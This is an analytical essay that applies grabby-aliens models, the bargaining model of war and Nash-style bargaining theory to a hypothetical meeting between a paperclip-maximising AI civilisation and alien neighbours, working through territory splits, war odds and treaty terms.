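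The two models can give different distances between civilisations, even for an equally full universe, because they differ on when expansion begins. If civilisations start expanding at a constant rate, a few early ones have had billions of years to spread, but if the rate rises steeply, many start at around the same time and meet before any has gone far. If Mills and his co-authors are right that there are no hard steps, the case for a steep rise is weaker, and the AI's nearest neighbour may be much further away than a billion light-years.

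Others doubt that humanity will meet anyone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* finds that the odds depend on how we reason from the fact that we exist. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, and it makes it almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations in the region humanity could affect. The self-sampling assumption instead treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. The version used in the paper gives about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilisations in that region, but this reverses for someone who is sure that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. No observation so far can settle which assumption is right.

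Soares guesses only that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, which is compatible with everything above. His guess adds little independent support, because he says Hanson heavily influenced his thinking about the question.

### Whether they would meet as near equals

Bargaining is most interesting when the two sides are nearly equal, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that they will be. If every head start from zero to 1,250 million years were equally likely in the running example, the split at first touch would be 60/40 or more even in only about 7% of cases. In half of cases, the older side would hold more than 96% of the combined volume. The final shares would be less extreme, but only a fifth of cases would end at about 60/40 or more even.

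That assumption is probably too pessimistic if hard steps are real, because they would make the birth rate rise steeply, and similar starting dates would then be more likely. But when Hanson and his co-authors simulate a power of 6 and half the speed of light, the middle half of starting dates still spans about 6 billion years. With a power of 12 and three-quarters of the speed of light, it spans about 2.6 billion. An 85-million-year gap is small by comparison. The 60/40 example makes the bargain easier to explain, but a typical meeting may well be more lopsided.

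### What else counts as a holding

Volume is a rough measure of what a side has. A galaxy that probes reached recently contains as much matter as one settled long ago, but it doesn't yet contain factories, telescopes or weapons. Olson treats this as a minor complication because self-reproducing spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than they need to cross the gap to the next one. If a galaxy takes 10 million years to develop fully, about 4% of the AI's territory and 5% of the aliens' in the 60/40 example would be unfinished when they first meet. However, all of the unfinished territory is at the frontier, where the two sides meet.

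Olson's rule also assigns each galaxy to whoever arrives first and doesn't account for whether the owner can keep it. A few probes orbiting one star are a weak claim to the galaxy's hundred billion others. In the 60/40 example, help from the AI's home system would take more than half a billion years to reach the point of contact, so a border's security depends on the defences already near it. How much military strength each side gets from its territory depends on what a war would be like.

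The value of a side's territory in a trade also depends on what that side has already done with the resources there. The aliens may have little use for a galaxy whose stars the AI has burned to make paperclips, even if that galaxy still counts towards the AI's volume. Unused matter and energy are worth more because either side can still use them for its own purposes.

Most of what is at stake may be space that neither side has reached. At first touch in the 60/40 example, the two sides together hold about one ten-thousandth of the volume that Olson's formulas eventually give them. Each side's claim to the rest depends on being able to get there first, and that claim loses value if the side stops to negotiate, because some galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year. For parties that care about the distant future, the final 54/46 split describes their positions better than the 60/40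 split at first touch. A party that heavily discounts the future would care more about what it already holds.

### Neighbours on other borders

The two-party formulas assume that nobody else is competing for the remaining space. Without other neighbours, the AI and the aliens in the running example would eventually hold over 10 billion galaxies each. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, other civilisations surround each one, so it typically gets no more than about 30 million galaxies. Third parties would then take most of the unclaimed space that the two sides might include in their treaty, and they would have no reason to respect its terms.

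Hanson and his co-authors find that the earliest civilisations tend to have the largest domains, while later ones often occupy small gaps between older neighbours. Olson calls a civilisation "trapped" if it runs into another domain in every direction before it reaches its maximum range. In one of his examples, a young civilisation sees two others starting to expand, each 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in its sky. It is trapped if all three can travel faster than about 0.76 of light speed. If the two neighbours are on opposite sides of the sky, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

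How much territory a civilisation gets depends on how many others are expanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one possible future in which about 150 grabby civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth gets about half of what it could have reached alone. In another, about 7,000 appear, and a civilisation from Earth gets around 0.1% of the region it could otherwise affect.

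Third parties also affect how much bargaining power territory gives each side. If the AI holds 60% of the combined volume but has five other hostile neighbours, it may have fewer resources to spare at this border than aliens who hold 40% and otherwise border only empty space. Hanson and his co-authors leave open what civilisations do after they meet, allowing for both war and peaceful borders. But their figures for final territory assume that each side stops where it meets another and keeps what it has.

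## What happens if they do not agree

If talks fail, each side must choose between attacking the other and guarding what it holds. The two sides would fare quite differently in a war than in an armed standoff, so the treaty terms they would accept depend on which one they expect.

### War and standoff in numbers

In the running example, with odds of winning that match the 60/40 holdings and a war that ruins 20 of the 100 galaxies, the fallbacks are 48 and 32. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of everything, a treaty is better than fighting for both sides when the AI's share x satisfies

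p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The distance between the two limits is always d. Better odds for the AI move the whole range upwards, but only a more destructive war makes it wider. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to a conflict on Earth. (His paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which must be a slip, since in this example it would put the upper limit at 32% and the lower one at 48%.)

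MSRayne assumes that each side's odds of winning equal its share of the territory, but physics doesn't require this. If the odds followed the square of each side's holdings, the AI would win 69% of the time and the fallbacks would be about 55 and 25 galaxies. A war might also have no winner. If the border never moved and each side lost a fifth of its galaxies, the AI would keep 48 and the aliens 32. Linear sides would value this the same as a winner-takes-all war at MSRayne's odds. Sides with the square-root goal would much prefer it, because they would value the winner-takes-all war only as much as a guaranteed 28.8 galaxies for the AI and 12.8 for the aliens.

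In an armed standoff, each side keeps what it has but uses some of it to guard the border. If guarding takes 5% of each side's share, the fallbacks are 57 and 38.

| If there is no deal | AI's fallback | Aliens' fallback | Surplus from a deal | AI shares both would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War | 48 | 32 | 20 | 48 to 68 |
| Standoff | 57 | 38 | 5 | 57 to 62 |

A standoff leaves much less to bargain over. Even the surplus of 5 requires a treaty that lets both sides stop guarding the border altogether. If they trusted each other only enough to cut their guards from 5% to 3%, the surplus would be 2.

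Either side can start a war alone, so a standoff lasts only while both prefer it to war, as they do with these numbers. The AI would need a better than 71% chance of winning before war was worth more to it than 57 galaxies, and the aliens would need a better than 47.5% chance. War is therefore tempting mainly to a side that is much stronger militarily than its share of territory would suggest.

War could also break out if keeping the peace used up too many resources. *The Causes of War*, a lecture outline, lists "costs of peace" among four reasons why rational parties fight. In this example, a war that destroyed a fifth of each side's holdings would look better than peace only if guarding consumed more than a fifth.

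### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

Soares expects something close to the standoff. He argues that by the time two spacefaring powers meet, both will have reached the highest level of technology that physics allows. He doesn't expect either to have an easy way to destroy a rival that spans many galaxies, and he thinks both would get more from trade than from a long war, whatever their ultimate goals. Humans often fight wars that aren't worth it, but Soares considers ways of finding profitable trades to be a technology too, and thinks ambitious species will probably develop them.

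He doesn't work through the weapons, but Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours does, presenting a 2025 analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The scenario is a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, each fully controlled by a mature civilisation.

Lasers would give no warning. If power stations across a whole galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts to one target, enough to blow apart a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can hit a star, which moves predictably, but not a habitat that has been changing course at random.

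Projectiles moving at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards a target as they approach. But they arrive more than a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch, and the defender only has to blind them or nudge them off course. Invasion ships are at an even greater disadvantage, because they must brake in full view and then fight an enemy with all its industry nearby. A defender expecting war would take its stars apart and spread the fuel among billions of moving habitats. Wiblin concludes that even a paperclip maximiser would end up with more paperclips by defending its own galaxy than by invading others.

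*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous online critique, objects that diffraction, the natural spreading of light, would ruin the long-range laser. The objection has some force, because focusing near-infrared light on a planet at that distance would require a mirror, or an array acting as one, millions of kilometres across. A civilisation that can enclose stars might build one. If it can't, the attacker loses its best surprise weapon, which strengthens the case for defence.

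Attackers would do much better against a species that still lives on planets. Janne Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) calculates that a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light would strike with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of his figure for the world's nuclear arsenal. At 99% of light speed, it would strike with about 20 times the arsenal's energy.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that travellers moving at very nearly the speed of light have a strong motive to hide, or to destroy possible enemies in advance, because rivals seem to emerge suddenly to them. Those heading for Earth could watch the whole history of human civilisation in less than a year of their own time.

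But the AI would learn about the aliens too late to destroy them while they were weak. In the running example, its probes first see the aliens leave home 65 million years before contact, by which time the aliens have been expanding for about 518 million years. Even a laser fired at the aliens' planet on the first day of the AI's expansion would arrive 915 million years after they began to leave it.

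A real war is most likely at the newly settled frontier. If both sides' probes reach the same galaxy at about the same time, neither has had time to build defences, and their information about each other is thousands of years old instead of millions. But if a galaxy takes 10 million years to develop, as assumed earlier, only four or five of the 100 galaxies are unfinished at first touch, and most of those are far from the other side.

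Ruining a galaxy may be much easier than capturing it. An attacker gains nothing it can use from a ruined galaxy, unless it wanted the galaxy ruined, and a retreating defender could wreck whatever it was about to lose. If destruction is that easy, conquest would be less attractive, but deliberate threats would be more dangerous.

Under known physics, a long standoff with some fighting at the frontier seems more likely than an all-out war. This is a judgement about weapons that nobody has built, and it would be wrong if either side found an unforeseen way to overwhelm a dispersed defender.

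### Retaliation and witnesses

Korhonen comes to a similar conclusion by asking whether an attacker could avoid punishment. He draws on the Cold War, when fear of retaliation helped to prevent a preventive nuclear strike. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking anyone else. If each step succeeds independently, the chance of being punished is

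1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄).

An attacker that is 95% sure of every step still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

A few survivors would be enough for the danger to persist. Korhonen gives the example of 5,000 people whose number grows by 1% a year. They could reach seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen says little more than 700), which is short for a civilisation planning over millions of years.

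Korhonen mostly has in mind civilisations confined to one planetary system. The aliens in the running example hold about 860,000 galaxies at contact. Even if the AI had a 99.999% chance of wiping them out in each galaxy, and the outcomes were independent, they would survive in eight or nine galaxies on average. The chance of leaving no survivors would be about one in 5,000.

On the other hand, a few surviving galaxies could do little harm to an AI that holds 1.3 million. Korhonen estimates that a believable threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of what an attacker has would deter it, partly because human governments find the loss of even ten cities unacceptable. For the AI, that is 13,000 to 130,000 galaxies. An AI with linear goals also has no threshold of unacceptable damage, and would give up 10% of its territory to gain 11%. The poor return on conquest should deter it more than the threat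 of retaliation.

Small thefts are harder to deter than large ones. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that can either buy resources from humans or steal them. It trades if humans can punish theft harshly and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If the AI seized a single border galaxy, the aliens might lose more in a war to recover it than the galaxy was worth. The AI could then take another. For the standoff to hold, the aliens need a limited response that takes few enough resources to use after every theft.

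Korhonen argues that other civilisations that witnessed an unprovoked attack would have reason to fear the attacker and perhaps to strike it first. Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) more formally models an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has located one neighbour, but can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. The agent can strike, collaborate or do neither.

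In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack in every later round. Over two such rounds, if nobody else intervenes, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 periods by striking first and 1.91 by doing neither. Striking first is the better choice whatever else the agent believes, as long as it puts the chance of intervention at 44.5% or less. Above that limit, striking is the worse choice under some beliefs about how the unseen parties would behave. Over 200 rounds, the limit falls to 3.9%.

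This weakens arguments for striking first that consider only two players, and Dam found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments assume a fixed set of players. Arguments for collaboration that ignore unseen parties have the same weakness, so this is not an argument for peace. The reasoning also does not fit a paperclip maximiser very well, since such an AI would give up some of its expected lifetime for enough extra paperclips.

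### Why rational sides might still fight

In the bargaining model, war always wastes something that a treaty could have shared out, so it is puzzling that wars happen at all. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) shows that under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would prefer to fighting. He argues that they might still fail to reach one, mainly because each side may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or because the sides may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. He gives less weight to a third reason, that the prize can't be divided.

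#### Private information

The two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose there are 100 galaxies to divide, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and the aliens think they have a 55% chance, the AI expects 60 galaxies from war and the aliens expect 44. No treaty can give both sides as much as they expect from war, because that would take 104 galaxies. With these losses, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to 125% or less.

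The two sides may misjudge each other's strength, even though superintelligences should be good at weighing evidence and could work out from physics what weapons the other might have. A defender that spreads out to protect itself also hides its strength, and telescopes show distant galaxies as they were millions of years ago. Neither side is likely to have fought such a war before. Each also has a reason to exaggerate. If the aliens could persuade the AI that their chance of winning was 50% instead of 40%, their apparent fallback would rise from 32 galaxies to 40. A side with saturating goals would also want to appear to have linear ones, because a side with linear goals demands more before it agrees not to fight.

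War can follow even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose the aliens can make one final offer, and the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 45% chance. A strong AI would accept no fewer than 60 galaxies, but a weak one would accept 36. If the aliens offer 60, they are sure to keep 40. If they offer 36, a weak AI accepts and they keep 64, but a strong AI fights and they can expect only 20. The low offer therefore leaves them with 42 on average, so linear aliens make it and accept an even chance of war. A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

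If good defences let a weak AI hold out in a standoff worth 57 galaxies to it, it will refuse an offer of 36. The aliens' best low offer is then 57, which leaves them 43 if the AI is weak and 20 if it is strong, for an average of 31.5. They do better by offering 60, which avoids war and leaves them 40. The two sides might remove the uncertainty about the AI's strength altogether if they could find a way to inspect each other's minds.

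#### Commitment

A side that expects to grow weaker may attack before that happens, because it can't trust its rival to honour today's terms once the rival is stronger. If both sides have reached the technological ceiling, neither will gain strength from new inventions, but their shares of territory will still change. In the running example, the AI's share falls from 60% at first touch to 54% once both sides have taken everything they can reach.

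Suppose that a war when the two sides first met would give the winner all of that space, minus a fifth lost in the fighting, and that each side's chance of winning equalled its share at the time. The AI could expect 48% from fighting and about 51% from waiting, after subtracting the resources used for guarding, so it would wait. If it had a head start of 250 million years, however, waiting would reduce its share from 77% to 61%. It could then expect 62% from fighting at once and 58% from waiting. The aliens would be willing to promise it more than 62% to avoid the war, but they would have good reason to seek new terms later.

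The danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Because defences are strong, the AI could hold 77% of the territory and still have less than a 77% chance of conquering the rest. The change is also slow and easy to predict, which makes it less dangerous than a sudden shift. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining successfully through continuous shifts in power.

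A large advantage from striking first would be harder to deal with. If striking first adds s to the attacker's chance of winning, a treaty must give the AI at least 0.8(0.6 + s) of the territory and the aliens at least 0.8(0.4 + s) to remove the temptation for both. If s is more than 12.5 percentage points, these shares add up to more than the whole territory, so no border would remove the temptation for both. An advantage of just over 7.5 points would be enough to make the aliens prefer attacking to continuing the standoff. It therefore matters a great deal whether a surprise attack could cripple a prepared defender.

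#### Indivisible stakes

Galaxies are easy to divide, but an aim such as ensuring that a certain practice exists nowhere in the universe is not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, notes in discussing Fearon that the parties could still draw lots. If the odds of winning a war were 60/40, for example, a lottery with the same odds would give each linear side the same chance of victory without destroying anything. But the loser would have to hand over the prize while it could still fight for it, which creates a commitment problem.

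### The comparison with a war between AI and humanity

Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would be unusually likely to fight. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and people may underestimate them. AIs may also gain power very quickly, which gives humans a reason to attack early and AIs a reason to attack first. He assumes the AIs have roughly human-level power, because if the gap in power were large enough, there would be nothing to negotiate.

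Goldstein's point about growing power applies least well to a meeting between two mature civilisations. It concerns AIs that keep improving as they get more data and computing power, or that redesign themselves. If Soares is right about the technological ceiling, both sides finished improving long before contact. The difficulty of measuring strength applies better, though here each side is equally hard for the other to assess.

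Goldstein's third concern is that the war might have no natural limits. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often settle on a limit because it is obvious to both, such as a coastline or a ban on one type of weapon. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians to which such limits could apply.

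The AI in this scenario has plenty of territory, and the gaps between galaxies are obvious boundaries. Distance also weakens an attacker, which it might not do in a war fought through computer networks on Earth. Both sides could easily recognise a rule against entering a galaxy that the other has settled. Rules about how to treat the inhabitants would be harder to agree on, because the aliens may have billions of civilians to protect while the AI has none.

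## How a division follows from each side's fallback

Both sides would accept a treaty that gives the AI between 48% and 68% of the galaxies if the alternative is war, or between 57% and 62% if the alternative is a standoff. The fallbacks do not determine a single division within those limits. For years, economists tended to think that theory couldn't do so either, and that the result would depend on bargaining ability, which they defined only vaguely. The mathematician John Nash challenged this view in a short paper.

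### Nash's rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few general conditions are enough to determine the result. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, lists them as four axioms:

- No other available deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
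- Rescaling a side's utility function makes no difference. It doesn't matter whether the AI counts paperclips singly or in thousands.
- If the sides would choose a certain deal from a wide set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the other options.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the deals that neither side likes less than its fallback, it selects the one with the largest value of

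(a(o) − a₀) × (b(o) − b₀),

which is the AI's gain over its fallback multiplied by the aliens' gain over theirs.

The proof starts by rescaling both utility functions so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the first one would have a product above 1. The real options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the gains can add up to 2 but no more. From this larger set, the sides would choose a gain of 1 each, by symmetry and efficiency. That deal is also among the real options, so by the last axiom the sides would choose it from those too.

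If both sides have linear goals, the product of their gains is largest when they gain the same number of galaxies. If the alternative is war, they split the surplus of 20 equally, so the AI gets 48 + 10 = 58 and the aliens get 32 + 10 = 42. Keeping the 60/40 border would give gains of 12 and 8, whose product is 96, compared with 100 for the equal split. If the alternative is a standoff, the surplus is only 5, and splitting it equally gives 59.5/40.5.

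The rule doesn't always produce a simple border. Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who value a book, a ball, a knife and other goods differently. The AI and the aliens might likewise value galaxies differently. Suppose that half the galaxies are rich in metals and half in long-lived stars, that the AI values each metal-rich galaxy at 1.5 and each of the others at 0.5, and that the aliens' values are the reverse. If a war would leave the winner with an even mixture, the fallbacks are still 48 and 32. Nash's rule then gives the AI all 50 metal-rich galaxies and the aliens the other 50, and each side values its share at 75. The AI gets fewer galaxies than in the 58/42 split, but they are worth 75 to it instead of 58.

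Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows what the other wants. Two powers that have just met might satisfy the first assumption, but probably not the last. He also limited the 1950 paper to cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. Applying the rule to powers that can attack each other means treating the result of a war as a fixed number and ignoring how either side might use threats to improve its share.

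### What saturating goals cost

Suppose now that the aliens' utility is the square root of their share, while the AI's goals remain linear. A war gives the aliens a 40% chance of holding 80% of the galaxies, so their fallback is 0.4 × √0.8, or about 0.358. If the AI's share is x, Nash's rule maximises

(x − 0.48) × (√(1 − x) − 0.358).

Under the solution, the AI gets about 69.5% and the aliens about 30.5%. Because of saturation, the aliens get 11.5 fewer galaxies out of 100, although their territory and their odds in a war are unchanged.

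The aliens get less because they have more to lose if bargaining ends in war. Suppose the AI demands 65 galaxies and the aliens offer it 58. The AI would rather hold out than accept 58 as long as it puts the chance of war below 41%. The aliens would rather hold out than accept the 35 that the AI's demand would leave them only if they put the chance below 19%. The economist Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the side that can tolerate less risk makes the next concession. John Harsanyi later showed that a series of such small concessions ends at Nash's solution (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

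Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general theorem in 1981, reported by Kıbrıs, that a bargainer does better under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In this scenario, the size of the effect depends on what happens without a deal.

| AI's goals | Aliens' goals | Split if the alternative is war | Split if the alternative is a standoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Linear | 58/42 | 59.5/40.5 |
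| Linear | Square root | 69.5/30.5 | 59.5/40.5 |
| Square root | Linear | 47.3/52.7 | 59.5/40.5 |
| Square root | Square root | 59.2/40.8 | 59.5/40.5 |

In the standoff, saturation makes almost no difference. Each side knows roughly what it will have if talks fail, so neither accepts a smaller share to avoid a gamble. The same is true of a war that nobody wins. If each side would lose a fifth of its galaxies in the fighting, the fallbacks would still be 48 and 32, but aliens with the square-root goal would get 41.7% instead of 30.5%. If a long standoff is the more likely result of failed talks, saturation matters much less than it does in the war figures. It matters again if the standoff might collapse. With an even chance that failed talks lead to a winner-takes-all war, the AI would get about 65%.

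A discussion of the online puzzle *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* contains an early version of this bargain. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether to start an AI aligned with human values or a paperclip maximiser. A commenter called cousin_it suggested that both AIs could gain by agreeing that whichever one was started would give 60% of the universe to paperclips and 40% to humanity. Humanity would prefer a certain 40% to an even chance of everything, while the paperclip maximiser would prefer 60% to the same gamble. The commenter acknowledged not explaining how the two would arrive at those numbers. If humanity's utility is the square root of its share, Nash's rule gives about 63% to paperclips and 37% to humanity, which is close to the commenter's guess.

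Kıbrıs describes a model in which each side reports a utility function and Nash's rule is then applied to the reports. When everyone knows that both sides want more territory, and only their attitude to risk is private, each side does best to report preferences that saturate as little as possible. Aliens who could convincingly claim linear utility would get 42% instead of 30.5%. The disadvantage described by the theorem about risk is therefore greatest for a side whose goals the other can inspect.

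### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Nash's last axiom is the controversial one. Suppose each side's gain is measured as a percentage of the most it could gain, and Nash's rule gives the AI and the aliens 75% each. An invention then allows a new treaty that gives the AI 100% and the aliens 70%, while every earlier option remains available. Nash's rule now selects the new treaty, because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. The aliens end up worse off, even though for any given gain to the AI they could now get at least as much as before.

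Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's last axiom and proved that the new set leads to a different unique solution. Their replacement axiom requires that a side never lose when the options expand but the other side's best possible result stays the same. The resulting rule gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example of the invention, lotteries between treaties would let each side reach about 77% of its maximum gain.

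With a linear AI, square-root aliens and war as the alternative, the rule starts from the most each side could get without driving the other to fight. The aliens would accept as little as 12.8% of the galaxies, so the AI could get at most 87.2%, a utility gain of 0.392 over its fallback. The aliens could get at most 52%, a gain of about 0.363. The rule gives each side about 54% of its maximum gain, which means 69.2% of the galaxies for the AI and 30.8% for the aliens. This is close to Nash's 69.5/30.5 split, and the two methods give the same split when both sides have linear goals.

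### Offers, delay and patience

Both rules describe where bargaining should end, but not how the two sides get there. Ariel Rubinstein proposed a procedure in 1982. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. This continues until someone accepts. Each side values a given gain less if it comes later, and neither can bind itself to an earlier demand.

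Rubinstein showed that under fairly mild conditions, the game has only one outcome in which neither side relies on a bluff. Each proposer offers the other just enough that accepting is as good as waiting to make a counter-offer. If one round of delay multiplies the value of a gain by δ₁ for the AI and δ₂ for the aliens, and the AI makes the first offer, its part of the surplus is

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

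With discount factors of δ₁ = 0.99 for the AI and δ₂ = 0.98 for the aliens, the AI gets 67.1% of the surplus if it moves first and 66.4% if the aliens do. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of moving first disappears, and two equally patient sides whose utility is linear in their share get half each. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky found in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that the outcome of this kind of bargaining approaches Nash's solution, whether the sides want to settle because they are impatient or because talks might break down. In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, the sides divide the surplus equally because whoever has the bigger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

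The procedure also clarifies which fallback matters. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues separates three ways a deal can fail to happen. The sides may talk forever, an accident may end the talks, or one side may walk out. Here, the standoff is what the sides live with while they talk, a clash at the frontier could be the accident, and a deliberate attack is a way of walking out.

According to the survey, the option of walking out affects the deal only if it is worth more to a side than the deal it would otherwise get. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, war is worth 48 to it, less than the 59.5 it would get from the deal the standoff leads to. A threat to start a war would therefore be empty, and the split should be 59.5/40.5. If the AI's chance of winning were 75%, war would be worth 60, and the aliens would have to offer 60, but no more, to keep the peace. Using war as the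 fallback in Nash's formula would instead give the AI 58 in the first case and 70 in the second.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two approaches on people in a laboratory and found that the prediction from strategic analysis performed well against the conventional one. In the theory, a small change in when a side may walk out can create several possible outcomes. The 1989 survey calls it worrying that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a similar model.

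Hostile neighbours would probably also act between offers, perhaps by raiding each other, building weapons or expanding their patrols. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, have the players play a separate game in every period without agreement. They found that sufficiently patient players can have many equilibria, some of them wasteful, and that even fully rational and informed players may delay agreement. A unique split therefore depends on the two sides doing little to each other between offers, which may not be true of two superintelligences.

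### Which rule two strangers would use

There is no agreed rule for the division, and Kıbrıs describes several besides those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. The egalitarian rule gives both sides the same gain in utility, which requires a common unit. Suppose the aliens have the square-root goal and war is the alternative. If owning everything counts as 1 for each side, the AI gets about 68.4%. If it counts as 1,000 for the AI and 1 for the aliens, the AI gets barely more than its fallback of 48%. The utilitarian rule, which also needs a common unit, maximises the total of the two utilities. On the equal scale, it gives the AI 75%. Each side would favour whatever unit helped it, so two strangers are unlikely to agree on either rule.

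Economists have tried to show that rational players would converge on Nash's rule. Kıbrıs reports a game by Eric van Damme in which each side announces a bargaining rule and demands the share that rule gives it. If the demands conflict, the sides rule out any division that gives either of them more than it just demanded, then apply their rules again to the divisions that remain. Suppose that the AI announces Nash's rule and the square-root aliens announce the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The AI demands 69.49% and the aliens 30.76%, which add up to slightly more than 100%. In the next round, the AI's demand stays the same, because removing divisions that Nash's rule did not choose doesn't change its choice. The aliens' demand falls to 30.63%, and it keeps falling towards 30.51%, the share they would get under Nash's rule. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is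 for both sides to announce Nash's.

The sides would first have to agree to play van Damme's game, so they could instead disagree about which game to play. Hervé Moulin designed another, in which the players bid for the right to make the first proposal, and it leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues doubt in their survey whether such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense, but a side that preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could raise the same doubt about van Damme's game.

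Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object to Nash's rule because each side's strength determines its fallback but has no further effect on how the surplus is divided. In their approach, the sides first agree on the 48 and 32 galaxies that war would give them, which leaves 20 in dispute. A war over those 20 alone would ruin 4 and leave the AI with 9.6 and the aliens with 6.4 in expectation, so the sides concede these amounts too, bringing the totals to 57.6 and 38.4. Repeating the argument leads to a 60/40 split. A more destructive war would not change this result, whereas under Nash's rule it would move the split towards equality however strong one side is, which Esteban and Sákovics find unappealing.

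The claim that a linear AI would have more to lose from war has a better defence than its critics allow. A war that ruined 90 of the 100 galaxies would reduce the AI's expected holding from 60 to 6 and the aliens' from 40 to 4, so the AI would lose more. The critics' argument also requires that a war over the last 20 galaxies leave the other 80 untouched. That is possible if both sides treat the gaps between galaxies as limits on fighting, but this is a strong assumption because they have failed to agree on anything else.

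The strangers might instead look for a focal point, a solution that stands out to both without discussion. The existing border is the best candidate. It lies inside the acceptable range whether the fallback is war or standoff, nobody has to move, and neither side needs to know the other's utility function. The border's 60/40 split is also Esteban and Sákovics's solution, which gives the AI an argument for it. The aliens could answer with Nash's 58/42. If both sides have linear utility, the gap is only 2% of the territory, but that is about 43,000 galaxies at first touch.

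In an online discussion of bargaining between AIs, one participant argued that a superintelligence wouldn't need humans to teach it the best bargaining mathematics. That argument assumes there is a best rule, but the dispute among economists makes this doubtful. Another participant replied that people could train so many early AIs to use the same bargaining rule that it becomes the focal point for later ones. That might help AIs from one planet coordinate, but aliens who had never heard of that planet would have no reason to follow its custom.

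### Fairness against power

An equal split is another obvious focal point. Two linear sides would both accept it to avoid the war. But if the alternative were the standoff, the AI would refuse it, because the standoff already gives it 57% and a paperclip maximiser would not give up part of its share out of generosity.

An aligned side that was richer might still not give up resources to make the division equal. Soares considers a meeting in which humanity's region is three times as large and rich as that of its alien neighbours, and thinks humanity probably shouldn't give away a third of its stars to equalise them. He thinks humans value fairness a great deal, and that part of the value of meeting aliens may come from their getting a just fraction of the universe, but he expects the gift to destroy more value than the added fairness would be worth. He allows an exception for bargains across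 counterfactual worlds, in which the lucky side gives because it would have received had it been unlucky, but guesses that each side would end up keeping what it could get.

If guarding the border would cost each side 5% of its holdings, Nash's rule gives the sides in Soares's example 73.75% and 26.25%, assuming linear goals. The poorer side gains little from bargaining, and equality would require the richer side to give away more than 23% of the total. Soares's argument is about aliens whose societies humans could admire. An aligned civilisation would have even less reason to give stars to a paperclip maximiser for the sake of fairness.

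Human bargainers sometimes put fairness ahead of gain. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the results. Explaining how far the results deviated from theory required including a bias towards refusing inequitable offers. Evolved aliens might have a similar bias, which could help them if the AI knew about it in advance.

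### How the split changes with odds, destruction and patience

For two linear sides that would otherwise fight a winner-takes-all war, Nash's rule gives the AI

x = p(1 − d) + d/2,

where p is its chance of winning and d is the fraction of everything that the war would destroy. The table gives the AI's share for several values, with a last column for aliens with the square-root goal.

| AI's chance of winning | Linear aliens, 20% destroyed | Linear aliens, 50% destroyed | Linear aliens, 90% destroyed | Square-root aliens, 20% destroyed |
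| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
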